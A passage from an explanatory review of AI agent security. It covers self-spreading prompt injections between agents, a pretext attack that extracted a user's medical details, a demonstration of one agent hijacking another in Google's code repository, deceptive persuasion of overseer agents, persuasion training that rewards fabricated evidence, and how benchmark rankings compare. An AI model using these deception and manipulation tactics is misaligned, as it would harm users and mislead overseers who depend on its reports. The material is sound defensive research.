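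All six agents leaked the data and forwarded the message. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

Each agent sent one message and each message worked, so *R* in the formula was 1 and the attack continued without growing. If the message had asked each agent to forward it twice, the number of compromised agents could have doubled every round until no new agents were left. But six successes don't show that the attack could cross the whole platform. An attack with a 54% success rate would still succeed six times in a row about once in forty tries, and with one message per agent it would usually stop quickly.

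In the most instructive test, described by Microsoft Research, the attacker told one agent that it was the "onboarding buddy" of a second agent and should ask about that agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages the victim disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The first agent then relayed the answers to the attacker. It had followed an order from someone with no authority over it, and the victim had believed a false story about why the first agent was asking. The victim received no suspicious command, so a filter that searched its messages for the attacker's instructions would have found nothing.

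In another test, the attacker used three accounts to contact agents about a fake audit, and each account named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents handed over information about their private conversations, and one added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, where it would carry more authority than a peer's message. Others refused, and one of them replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research gives no success rate for this attack.

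Microsoft Research argues that testing agents one at a time would miss all these failures. That seems too strong for the chain of six, since a tester could send the message to one agent and see whether it leaks the data and forwards the instructions. But such a test would miss the loop and wouldn't show how many other agents each one can reach.

Microsoft Research also contrasts the network with an earlier simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. But the network contained no Claude agents, so the difference could come from the choice of model. The contrast therefore doesn't show that a model that is safe alone becomes unsafe in a network.

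### Two reports of attacks in 2026

*AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (OECD, 2026), an incident database entry from August 2026, describes how attackers could have used agents in a Google code repository to obtain credentials and tamper with proposed changes. The original account, *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), describes a demonstration by the security company Pillar, although the OECD title could give the impression that criminals had attacked Google.

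Google ran two kinds of agent in the repository. One sorted the code changes that outsiders proposed, and could label and comment on them. The other had more tools but followed instructions only from trusted accounts. Because Google had given the first agent a trusted account, Lisichkin suspected that an outsider could get that agent to write a comment that the second agent would accept as an instruction.

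Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the system. The first agent initially ignored the planted text, but obeyed once Lisichkin presented the comment as a routine step under the project's guidelines. The second agent then ran as ordered. An attacker could have used this to forge signs that a harmful change had passed review, but a person would still have had to merge the change. Google therefore paid no reward, though it credited the finding and made the repository more secure.

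Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. In an abstract for the DEF CON security conference, Lisichkin calls it only "one of the first documented" paths of this kind. The more modest claim fits the evidence better because, although the flaw was in a live repository, Lisichkin tested the hand-off in a copy.

Only the first half of this attack resembles a jailbreak or an ordinary prompt injection. The attacker had to find wording that would fool the first agent, and a model's record against such attacks might help predict how hard that would be. The attacker didn't have to fool the second agent, because the order really did come from a trusted account. Lupinacci and colleagues' second agent likewise ran a command with no manipulative message around it. In both cases, the instruction gained authority when an agent passed it on.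 Checking the sender's identity can't prevent this, since it confirms which account sent the message but not who came up with the instruction.

Antipov (2026) describes the same weakness in a Russian trade-press article from October, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through trusted MCP connections"). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Antipov explains that a compromised agent's requests can look like trusted internal commands, so the agent that receives them may check them less strictly than messages from outside.

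The idea comes from *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint that the security specialist Anas Mohiuddin Syed published in May. It describes attacks that enter through one protocol, such as the one an agent uses to reach its tools, and exploit the trust between protocols to gain abilities available only through another, such as the one it uses to delegate work to other agents. Antipov's article describes chains that Syed demonstrated, not an outbreak among working agents. The two software flaws the article lists are also weak evidence of infection between agents, because neither depends on one agent accepting another's claims or following its instructions. The flaw in a Google product let an attacker redirect a server's requests to internal addresses, and the flaw in a product from the security company Rapid7 let an attacker insert data into a database query.

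## Agents that persuade other agents

The supplier's agent can try to persuade the purchasing agent instead of giving it an order. It can write that the chairs arrived on Tuesday, or that a late payment would put next month's deliveries at risk. If the purchasing agent finds either point convincing, it approves the invoice. Persuasion changes what the target believes or how it weighs its reasons, but the target still makes the decision.

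If one agent persuades another to pay for chairs that never arrived, a refusal test can miss the problem completely, because paying for delivered chairs breaks no rule. The paying agent's explanation will look like good bookkeeping, so only someone who knows that no chairs arrived can spot the mistake. Attackers also use persuasion to get forbidden content from chat models, as in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, but those models can apply a rule against producing it.

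### Changing a model's mind

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, paired a persuader model with a target model. The target rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 before and after the persuader argued for it. Some claims were matters of opinion and others were falsehoods, such as the idea that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in your stomach. The researchers scored the change as a share of the change still possible, so a target that moved from 2 to 4 had gone two thirds of the way to full agreement.

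In nine-turn conversations about falsehoods, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were over 50% more resistant to persuasion than the next most resistant model. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o resisted a single argument fairly well but was persuaded more than GPT-4o mini in longer conversations. A model's resistance relative to other models therefore depended on the topic and the length of the conversation.

Some of the apparent persuasion was a misunderstanding. Llama 3.3 70B once gave the watermelon claim full support because the claim, as a humorous exaggeration, could be "a useful educational tool." When the researchers asked about the falsehoods again in multiple-choice form, GPT-4o mini's choice agreed with its rating 98% of the time but Llama's only 69%, so Llama's ratings may overstate how easily it is persuaded.

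In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model argue for wrong answers to exam questions that a target model had already answered correctly. Sharing the persuader's private reasoning along with its argument made the target more likely to switch. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with other text to see why.

| What the persuader sent with its argument | Share of targets' answers that switched to the persuader's |
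|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

Most of the gain came from length, and repetition worked better than real reasoning. Content still mattered, because reasoning taken from another model, which may have contradicted the argument, was less persuasive than no reasoning at all. Targets that reasoned before answering were misled less often, by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader hid its reasoning and by 10.4 points when the persuader shared it.

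In Zhao and colleagues' study, stronger models were harder to persuade but not much better at persuading. In Panfilov and colleagues' jailbreak tests, by contrast, more capable attackers did much better. Zhao and colleagues' questions were simple, so a strong persuader may have had little chance to use its skill.

A friendly conversation can also make the same argument more effective. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, let two copies of a model build rapport for three turns before one tried to change the other's mind. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 were all more easily persuaded by the same arguments after building rapport. A model's stated trust in its partner didn't help predict how easily it was persuaded, because the two had little correlation, or a strongly negative one. The models also didn't consistently trust other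 AI models more than they trusted users, which is another reason to doubt Lupinacci and colleagues' view that models inherently trust their peers.

### Winning an overseer's approval

A changed opinion matters more when the agent being persuaded has to make a decision. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a request that deserved rejection and another agent the power to approve it. The requests were a business proposal that conflicted with a privacy policy, code with a security flaw, and a research report that departed from its registered plan. Six leading models played the requester against three overseers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini.

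The researchers told the requester to persuade honestly, deceive or coerce, and compared the approval rate with that of a requester with no such instruction. For coercion, they gave the requester tools that could cause trouble for the overseer or a named person.

| Instruction to the requester | Rise in approval rate, all runs | Rise when the requester tried the tactic as instructed |
|---|---|---|
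| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points |
| Persuade honestly | 18.9 points | 17.7 points |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points |

Repeated asking may explain part of each increase. An ordinary run ended at the overseer's first decision, whereas a requester using a tactic could continue after a rejection and send up to four messages in all. But the same limit applied to all three tactics, so repeated asking doesn't explain why deception did so much better than honest persuasion.

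The honest persuaders were told not to fabricate anything, but 57% of their conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of ordinary runs. The rise is still 17.7 points when those conversations are excluded (right-hand column), so false claims don't seem to account for the whole effect. However, the graders counted a claim as false only if the scenario's documents contradicted it. In the code review, requesters often made claims about the wider system that nobody could check, and the overseer repeated them as fact.

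Overseers handled threats much better. They named the coercion in 80% of the rejections that followed a threat, and in 77% they said it had no bearing on the decision. Smith and colleagues conclude that resistance to open pressure offers little assurance against deception. The same concern applies to jailbreak tests, because a jailbreak request often gives the model a reason for suspicion, while a claim that the chairs arrived on Tuesday gives the purchasing agent none.

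The tactics also worked between agents of equal rank. In a negotiation over a meeting time, deceivers got their preferred slot in 69.7% of runs and persuaders in 36.3%, compared with 2.7% for agents told to negotiate fairly. But 34.9% of the persuaders' negotiations ended with no meeting, often because the persuader rejected a compromise. In another test, one research agent tried to steer another agent's AI safety project in an unproductive direction. Persuasion raised the share of projects that changed direction by 21 percentage points on average, and by more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade another copy of itself. Other attackers had little or no effect, so the choice of attacker mattered more here than in Zhao and colleagues' exam questions.

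### Training an agent to persuade

The requesters in those tests were general-purpose models. A supplier could instead train its agent on thousands of negotiations and reward it for changing the other side's mind. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what such training does, using records of trials at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was

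*r* = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1 *r*_f

where *μ*₀ and *μ*₃ are the juror's probabilities at the start and end, and *r*_f is a small bonus for correct formatting. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the prosecutor told the truth.

With a juror that started at 0.1, the most a model could add was 0.9. Before training, Qwen3-4B added 0.49 on average and Qwen3-8B added 0.37. After training, both added 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. For example, in the 1804 trial of a man who had shot someone he took for a ghost, a prosecutor claimed, with no basis in the evidence, that nobody had reported a phantom that night.

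The prosecutor gave false information more often after training against a more sceptical juror. It did so in 73% of trials when the juror started at 0.5, and in nearly all trials when the juror started at 0.1. If a company makes its purchasing agent harder to convince, suppliers' agents trained against it might therefore learn to lie, unless the purchasing agent also checks what they tell it.

Honest methods could have earned high rewards too. Across 8,800 conversations, the juror's belief changed more in conversations that used logical appeals, and also in those that used false information or misrepresentation. The reward didn't distinguish honest methods from deceptive ones. The trained models also became worse at recognising fabrications when researchers asked them whether a claim matched the evidence, so some of their false claims may have been errors rather than deliberate lies. Asking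 an agent whether it lied is therefore a weak check. In Smith and colleagues' tests, deceivers later admitted to between 18% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 100% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of their false claims.

The same models had trained only on trials, but they also fabricated more when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes another training method that rewards a persuader for changes in the target's belief during the conversation. The resulting agents also persuaded models that weren't used in their training. A supplier may therefore be able to train its agent against a substitute model, without access to the purchasing company's agent. Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the prosecutor which methods were acceptable and penalising it for using others, but that protects the purchasing agent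 only if the supplier wants an honest agent.

It is hard to tell in advance which models are the most dangerous persuaders. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 led on two tests and came last on another. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of the disagreement came from models that refused some tasks, especially manipulative ones. A low score may therefore show that a model won't manipulate people on request, which is weak evidence of what it could do after a supplier retrained it.

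### Effects on later work

Persuasion might also affect an agent's work on an unrelated task. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a persuasive exchange to an agent's conversation before giving it a task. In one example, the exchange turned the agent against geoengineering research, and the agent then had to look up ways to quit smoking. Another AI model wrote the arguments, but the agent received them as part of an ordinary conversation with its user. The main tests used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

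In web research, persuasion increased working time by 56% and the number of sites visited by 16.3%. In coding, the persuaded agent finished faster and made larger revisions. These changes in behaviour are not clearly harmful. The researchers had worried that a persuaded agent would consult fewer sources, but theirs consulted more.

Agents that changed their opinions more readily didn't reliably show larger changes in their later work. This may be because their opinions were unstable to begin with. With no persuasive tactic, GPT-4.1 nano switched sides and kept its new opinion in 52% of trials, compared with 63% to 69% when the researchers used a tactic. Llama 3.1 8B switched more often without a tactic (87%) than with any of the five they tried. When a model changes its mind that easily, the number of times it does so is a poor measure of how well it resists arguments.

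### One stubborn agent in a group

A company might try to protect itself by having several agents discuss each disputed invoice. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analysed such groups with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people's opinions change. In each round, every agent mixes its starting view with what the others currently think. In a simplified form, agent *i*'s belief in the next round is

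*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *λ*ᵢ) *s*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's starting view, *λ*ᵢ is its openness to influence, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention it gives to agent *j*. The full version also lets an agent give extra weight to its own latest view.

Suppose three of the company's agents discuss the chairs with the supplier's agent. A belief of 0 means that the chairs didn't arrive, and 1 means that they did. The company's agents start at 0, and the supplier's agent stays at 1 whatever anyone tells it. Each company agent gives equal weight to the other three, so the attacker's weight *w* is 1/3. When beliefs stop changing, each company agent's belief *b* must satisfy

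*b* = *λ* [*w* + (1 − *w*) *b*]

which gives

*b* = *λw* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *w*))

The company's agents settle at a belief of 0.75 when *λ* = 0.9 and 0.25 when *λ* = 0.5. If they pay the supplier whenever their belief is above 0.5, they pay in the first case but not the second. The attacker in this model doesn't need a clever argument. It only needs to have some of every agent's attention and never change its position.

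Extra rounds help the attacker. With *λ* = 0.9, the company's agents reach 0.30 after one round, 0.48 after two and 0.59 after three, so stopping after two rounds would have prevented the payment. Each additional honest agent helps the company by reducing the attacker's share of attention, but it helps much less if the agents are very open to influence.

| Openness (*λ*) | 3 honest agents | 5 | 10 | 27 |
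|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Twenty-seven agents that are very open to persuasion are no safer than three moderately stubborn ones. If the agents give no weight to their starting views (*λ* = 1), the attacker eventually convinces them all, however many there are.

Abedini and colleagues report that the Friedkin-Johnsen model closely matched how real AI agents behaved. They tested several model families and tasks, in groups where everyone talked to everyone and in groups where all messages passed through one central agent. Earlier work had found that the simpler DeGroot model, in which agents don't hold on to their starting views, fitted AI agents poorly. This suggests that AI agents do hold on to their starting views to some extent. But the Friedkin-Johnsen model has several adjustable numbers for each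 agent, which makes a close fit easier. A company would also need to measure its own agents' openness before using the formula, and the opinion experiments suggest that openness varies with the topic and tone of the conversation.

Experiments with debating models broadly support the warning about a single attacker. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that one adversary making coherent, confident and misleading arguments could significantly change a group's answers. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) reports that an adversary still did substantial damage when researchers added agents or rounds. The formula may explain this, since going from three very open agents to five only lowers their belief from 0.75 to 0.64.

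Asking a separate judge to decide may not help either. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one copy of a model gave a true answer, a second defended a false one, and a third chose between them. The judge sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence. All five models tested were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do better.

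*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) followed 55 policy statements through networks modelled on real social networks. It found that agents without a persuasive goal still passed on some influence, though less than the agents assigned to persuade. When the researchers questioned agents separately, they found changes of opinion that the agents had rarely mentioned in their messages. A company that reads only its agents' messages could therefore fail to notice when they start to believe the supplier's story.

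### Persuasion, jailbreaks and correction

No study here measures how easily the same models give in to both jailbreaks and persuasion by other agents. Smith and colleagues deliberately excluded jailbreaks. Bozdag and colleagues describe the GPT models as resistant to "being jailbroken", but they mean that those models rejected false claims, which is a different skill from refusing forbidden requests.

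Results from separate studies are weak evidence that one model may resist persuasion better than another but resist jailbreaks less well. GPT-4o resisted falsehoods much better than Llama 3.3 70B in Bozdag and colleagues' tests, but it gave in on nearly twice as many requests as Llama 3.1 70B in Hagendorff and colleagues' jailbreak study. The Llama versions and the methods differ, so the same models still need to be tested for both.

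*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) comes closest to such a test. The researchers tried to change nine models' answers to multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and safety. This doesn't measure jailbreak success, because a model persuaded to pick the wrong answer to a safety question may still refuse to help with something dangerous. But the study also tested whether models accepted good corrections. A measure of resistance alone would count accepting them as a failure.

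GPT-4o initially answered 55.9% of the knowledge questions correctly. After three rounds of misleading arguments, that fell to 27.3%, which means it had abandoned about half of its correct answers. After three rounds of arguments for the right answer, it rose to 93.5%, because GPT-4o had corrected 85% of its mistakes. A model that never changed its mind would have stayed at 55.9% in both cases. If a share *h* of the arguments GPT-4o hears are for the right answer, listening pays when

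93.5*h* + 27.3(1 − *h*) > 55.9

or when *h* is above about 43%. That makes listening to the company's own warehouse agent a good bet, since it is usually right about deliveries. The supplier's agent is a worse bet on a disputed invoice, because it has a reason to argue for payment whether or not the chairs arrived.

Developers can also train models to better tell good arguments from bad ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) describes training on branching conversations between models, in which the right response was sometimes to hold firm and sometimes to accept a correction. The trained models resisted misinformation and still accepted corrections. However, the training used trivia questions, whose answers are easier to check than a supplier's account of a delivery.

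An agent that can't judge an argument can still ask for evidence. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026) had eight models take turns as a friendly fundraiser and as the holder of a $100 budget. On average, GPT-5.2 gave at most 10% of its money to any opponent, while Mixtral lost up to 65%. Targets that asked for proof, such as credentials, tended to keep more of their money (a correlation of 0.38), while those that flatly refused tended to do slightly worse (−0.14). These are only correlations, and a target may refuse more often when it is already under heavy pressure. Still, asking for proof suits the purchasing agent's job. With a signed delivery note from the warehouse, it can pay for chairs that arrived and reject an invoice for chairs that didn't, however persuasive the supplier's agent is.

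## Do models that resist jailbreaks also resist manipulation as agents?

A company choosing a model for its purchasing agent can look up how well the candidates resist chat jailbreaks, but it will find much less about how well they resist manipulation by a supplier's agent. If the models rank in the same order on both, the company can pick the one with the best chat score.

Most experiments on agents can't test whether models that resist jailbreaks also resist manipulation as agents. Some covered too few models. Jain and colleagues, for example, tested only three, which had nearly opposite weaknesses in two scenarios. Lupinacci and colleagues tested 18, but most failed regardless of who sent the command, so there was little difference to rank them by. Two studies from 2026 come closer to answering the question because they ran several safety benchmarks on the same models.

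### What the benchmarks ask of a model

Four benchmarks matter most here, and they put the model in quite different positions.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Where the attack comes from | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Answer a forbidden request in chat | The user, who adds a jailbreak | Giving a harmful answer |
| AgentHarm | Carry out a harmful task with tools | The user, who asks for it openly | Completing parts of the task |
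| InjecAgent | Take the next step after reading one tool result | Text hidden in that result | Following the hidden instruction |
| AgentDojo | Do office work in simulated email, Slack, travel and banking software | Text hidden in data the agent looks up | Achieving the attacker's goal |

StrongREJECT and AgentHarm test whether a model refuses harmful requests from its own user. The other two test whether it ignores an outsider's instructions, which may look harmless. In one AgentDojo case, the attacker tries to get the agent to book an expensive hotel.

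AgentDojo is the more realistic of the two injection tests. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines 97 user tasks with various attacker goals to make 629 test cases. The agent has to choose its own tools, and a program then checks the inbox or bank account to see what happened. InjecAgent only gives the model a poisoned tool result, so it doesn't test planning.

A weak model can look safe on these agent tests because it fails at the harmful task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

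### Comparing two rankings

Scores from different benchmarks aren't on the same scale, so researchers compare the order in which each benchmark puts the models. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

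*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports AgentHarm and InjecAgent scores for the same 18 models. The table shows six of them, with 1 as the safest rank.

| Model | AgentHarm rank | InjecAgent rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 17 | 256 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 2 | 11 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 15 | 144 |
| Nova-Lite | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13 | 1 | 144 |
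| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 4 | 144 |

These six add up to 769 and the other twelve models add 430, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks. The correlation is therefore

*ρ* = 1 − (6 × 1,199) / (18 × 323) ≈ −0.24

The correlation of −0.24 across 18 models is a new calculation from the paper's rounded scores. The paper reports −0.33 for 19 models. If the two benchmarks were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.24 would still occur about one time in three with 18 models, so it is weak evidence of a negative relationship. But a company that chose Llama-3.1-8B because it came first on AgentHarm would have got one of the models most vulnerable to injections.

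Even that example is uncertain, because InjecAgent's scores count only the replies that the scoring program could interpret, which for Llama-3.1-8B was 116 of 300. The model's resistance to injections could be anywhere from 12.3% to 73.7%, depending on how the rest are counted. The correlation is −0.06 if every uninterpretable reply counts as a successful attack, and −0.20 if they all count as safe. None of these versions suggests that models that refuse harmful tasks also resist injections.

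### Jailbreaks, harmful tasks and injections

The predicted ranking is based on chat jailbreaks, so a more direct test is whether a model's jailbreak score predicts its agent scores. Wang and colleagues measured this on models released in 2024 and 2025. They sent each model 50 StrongREJECT prompts with each of three jailbreak templates from *Jailbroken*: a role-play, one that discouraged common refusal phrases, and one that told the model how to begin its reply. The role-play alone would have been a poor test, because 11 of 22 models refused every request that used it.

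More knowledgeable models might do better on every safety test, and that alone could make the rankings agree. The researchers therefore adjusted for scores on two exams, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions). They predicted each model's rank on each safety test from its rank on the exams, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted ranks.

| Agent test compared with jailbreak resistance | Models | Adjusted rank correlation | 95% interval |
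|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | 19 | +0.72 | +0.17 to +0.97 |
| Resisting injections (InjecAgent) | 21 | +0.21 | −0.36 to +0.67 |

Suppose a buyer compares two models with similar exam scores and picks the one that resists jailbreaks better. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 means that this model will also do better on AgentHarm about 76% of the time. With a correlation of 0.21, it will do better on InjecAgent about 57% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

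The intervals are wide partly because models from the same developer resemble each other. The 19 models in the first row come from only eight developers, so they carry less information than 19 unrelated models would. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly sampling developers at random, with replacement, and recalculating the correlation each time.

AgentHarm and the chat jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with a harmful request from its user, which makes the strong result for AgentHarm less surprising. AgentHarm adds tools and leaves out the jailbreak. Both tests also used AI graders from OpenAI. When the researchers gave seven AI models neutral descriptions of the tests, all seven put these two in the same category, and most put InjecAgent in a different one.

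Given this correlation, a chat score may still help a buyer judge which of two models will refuse more often as an agent, though it can't predict how often either will refuse, as Kumar and colleagues' results for GPT-4o showed. Two checks make this more convincing. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, but the correlation was still +0.67 with a separate measure of refusals. Models that did well on AgentHarm also didn't refuse more harmless requests than others (a correlation of −0.01 across 17 models), so general reluctance to help probably doesn't explain their scores.

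Missing data is a bigger worry because Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B had jailbreak scores but no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to +0.46 and its interval would include zero.

The injection test is closer to the case of the supplier's agent, but its result is inconclusive. The researchers calculate that with 18 models, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62. They would detect a correlation of 0.4, which could be quite useful to a buyer, only about 35% of the time. The two intervals in the table also overlap too much to establish that jailbreak scores predict refusals better than they predict resistance to injections.

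The same project shows that correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. Wang and colleagues initially had results for seven models on AgentHarm and R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Models that were better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with the full set of 18, leaving out a single developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

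The models are also old. The panel's only Anthropic model is Claude-3-Haiku, and its OpenAI models include GPT-4o and o3-mini. The researchers later extended the jailbreak test to 41 models, some from 2026, but didn't run the agent benchmarks on the new ones. The correlation between exam scores and jailbreak resistance was +0.08 in the original panel and +0.34 in the larger one. That change could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that correlations found in older models hold for newer ones.

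The larger panel suggests that the developer matters a lot. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored as high as 0.98 or 0.99 for jailbreak resistance, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.37 and Mistral-Large 0.09. But those last two models did reasonably well on InjecAgent, at 0.76 and 0.81. A developer that puts little effort into refusals can evidently still produce a model that ignores many injected commands, at least the simple ones in that benchmark.

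### A column that may be upside down

The other study seems to give a much clearer answer. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach an assigned performance target. The researchers measured agreement between the four model rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. They found *W* = 0.10 (*p* = 0.94) and concluded that the rankings are essentially unrelated.

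That value is low even for unrelated rankings. For *m* rankings without ties, the average rank correlation between pairs is

(*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

With four benchmarks, unrelated rankings would give a *W* of about 0.25 on average. A *W* of 0.10 means an average correlation of −0.2 between benchmarks, so they disagree slightly more than expected by chance. Entering one benchmark's scores in the wrong direction could produce such a result.

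This seems to have happened with the AgentDojo scores. The reported attack success rate is 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in up to 250 cases each. That would be surprising even for a model that never resists, because some of the attackers' goals take many steps and agents make mistakes. The same three models never followed an injection in InjecAgent. Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, has the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo, at 40%.

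Older models did far better on the same benchmark. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the test in a public library of AI evaluations hosted by the UK government, reports attack success rates of 31.4% for GPT-4o and 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues appear to have used this version, since their results include a set of tasks added for it.

The error probably comes from the word "security". Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus the benchmark's security score. But in the original AgentDojo benchmark, as Debenedetti and colleagues describe it, the security function checks whether the attacker has achieved the goal, so one minus that value is the share of attacks that failed. Inspect Evals is confusing on this point because it defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, then equates it with the attack success rate, which is the opposite.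 CAISI, which also used AgentDojo, counts an agent as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

Li and colleagues argue that the three perfect scores reflect real vulnerability rather than an artefact, because models ranked similarly across the benchmark's workspaces. But the rankings would be just as similar if the scores were reversed in every workspace.

A misreading is therefore likely, but one result fits the published direction better. Llama 4 Maverick followed 42% of injections in InjecAgent, so a rate of 92% on AgentDojo seems more plausible than the 8% it would have if the column were reversed. A rate of 8% is still possible, because a model can be easy to fool but not capable enough to complete the attacker's task. The scoring program's output for a few individual runs would settle the question.

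Reversing the column changes the conclusion considerably. These figures are new calculations from the paper's rounded scores, using the 11 models with complete results.

| Measure | As published | AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among all four benchmarks (*W*, ignoring ties) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Rank correlation between AgentHarm and AgentDojo | −0.32 | +0.32 |
| The same correlation without Grok 4.20 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

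(The first figure differs from the published 0.10, perhaps because of rounding and the treatment of ties.)

With the column reversed, the benchmarks agree to some extent, and the strongest correlation between any two of them changes direction. In the published results, models that resisted injections on AgentDojo were more likely to break rules to reach a target (Kendall's *τ* = −0.53, a different measure of rank correlation). After the reversal, those models were less likely to break rules. Neither correlation would be statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons the researchers made.

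But the corrected figures only weakly support the idea that a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another. Grok 4.20 would be the least safe model on every benchmark, and without it the rankings on AgentHarm and AgentDojo are almost unrelated. The other ten models are also hard to tell apart. All of them scored zero on InjecAgent, and their AgentHarm scores ranged only from 0.04 to 0.20, with 50 tasks each. Even the 95% intervals for GPT-5.4, one of the two safest (0.01 to 0.13), and Kimi K2.5, the least safe of the ten (0.11 to 0.33), overlap, so much of the order could be luck. The study also did not test chat jailbreaks, so it can only compare injections with harmful requests made openly.

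### Signs of a common factor

The best evidence that some models are more secure in general comes from b3, a benchmark for the models inside agents. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) froze ten imaginary applications at the moment when an attack would reach the model, rather than simulating whole agents. They then inserted the attack and scored the model's next output from 0 to 1. In one application, an attacker uses a poisoned travel website to try to get a phishing link into a holiday itinerary. In another, a user tries to make a mental health chatbot swear.

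The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to break the applications. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and the researchers kept the 210 most effective. Each application had three levels of defence: a basic system prompt, a stronger one, and the basic one with the same model checking the output. The researchers tested 34 models, some both with and without reasoning. They tried 21 attacks on each application at each level, five times each, which produced 3,150 outputs per configuration, far more than in the other studies.

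Roughly the same models did best and worst at all three levels of defence. The ranking was also roughly stable between attacks that a user typed and attacks hidden in outside material, and between applications with and without tools. This suggests that resistance to users and resistance to outsiders are related.

The models' ranking was much less stable when Bazinska and colleagues divided the attacks into six narrower types, such as getting the model to make a forbidden tool call or reveal its instructions. They advise developers to choose a model for their particular use. A buyer might therefore use the overall ranking to rule out the weakest models, but not to choose among the best.

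The typed attacks also aren't quite chat jailbreaks. Of the four applications that test them, only the mental health chatbot involves forbidden content. In the others, the user tries to extract the system prompt, list the agent's tools or send an email in the chief executive's name. These attacks mostly break the deploying company's rules. Resistance to attacks from both users and web pages may therefore depend on how well a model sticks to its system prompt. Bazinska and colleagues note that some models stood out on content safety, the category closest to jailbreaks.

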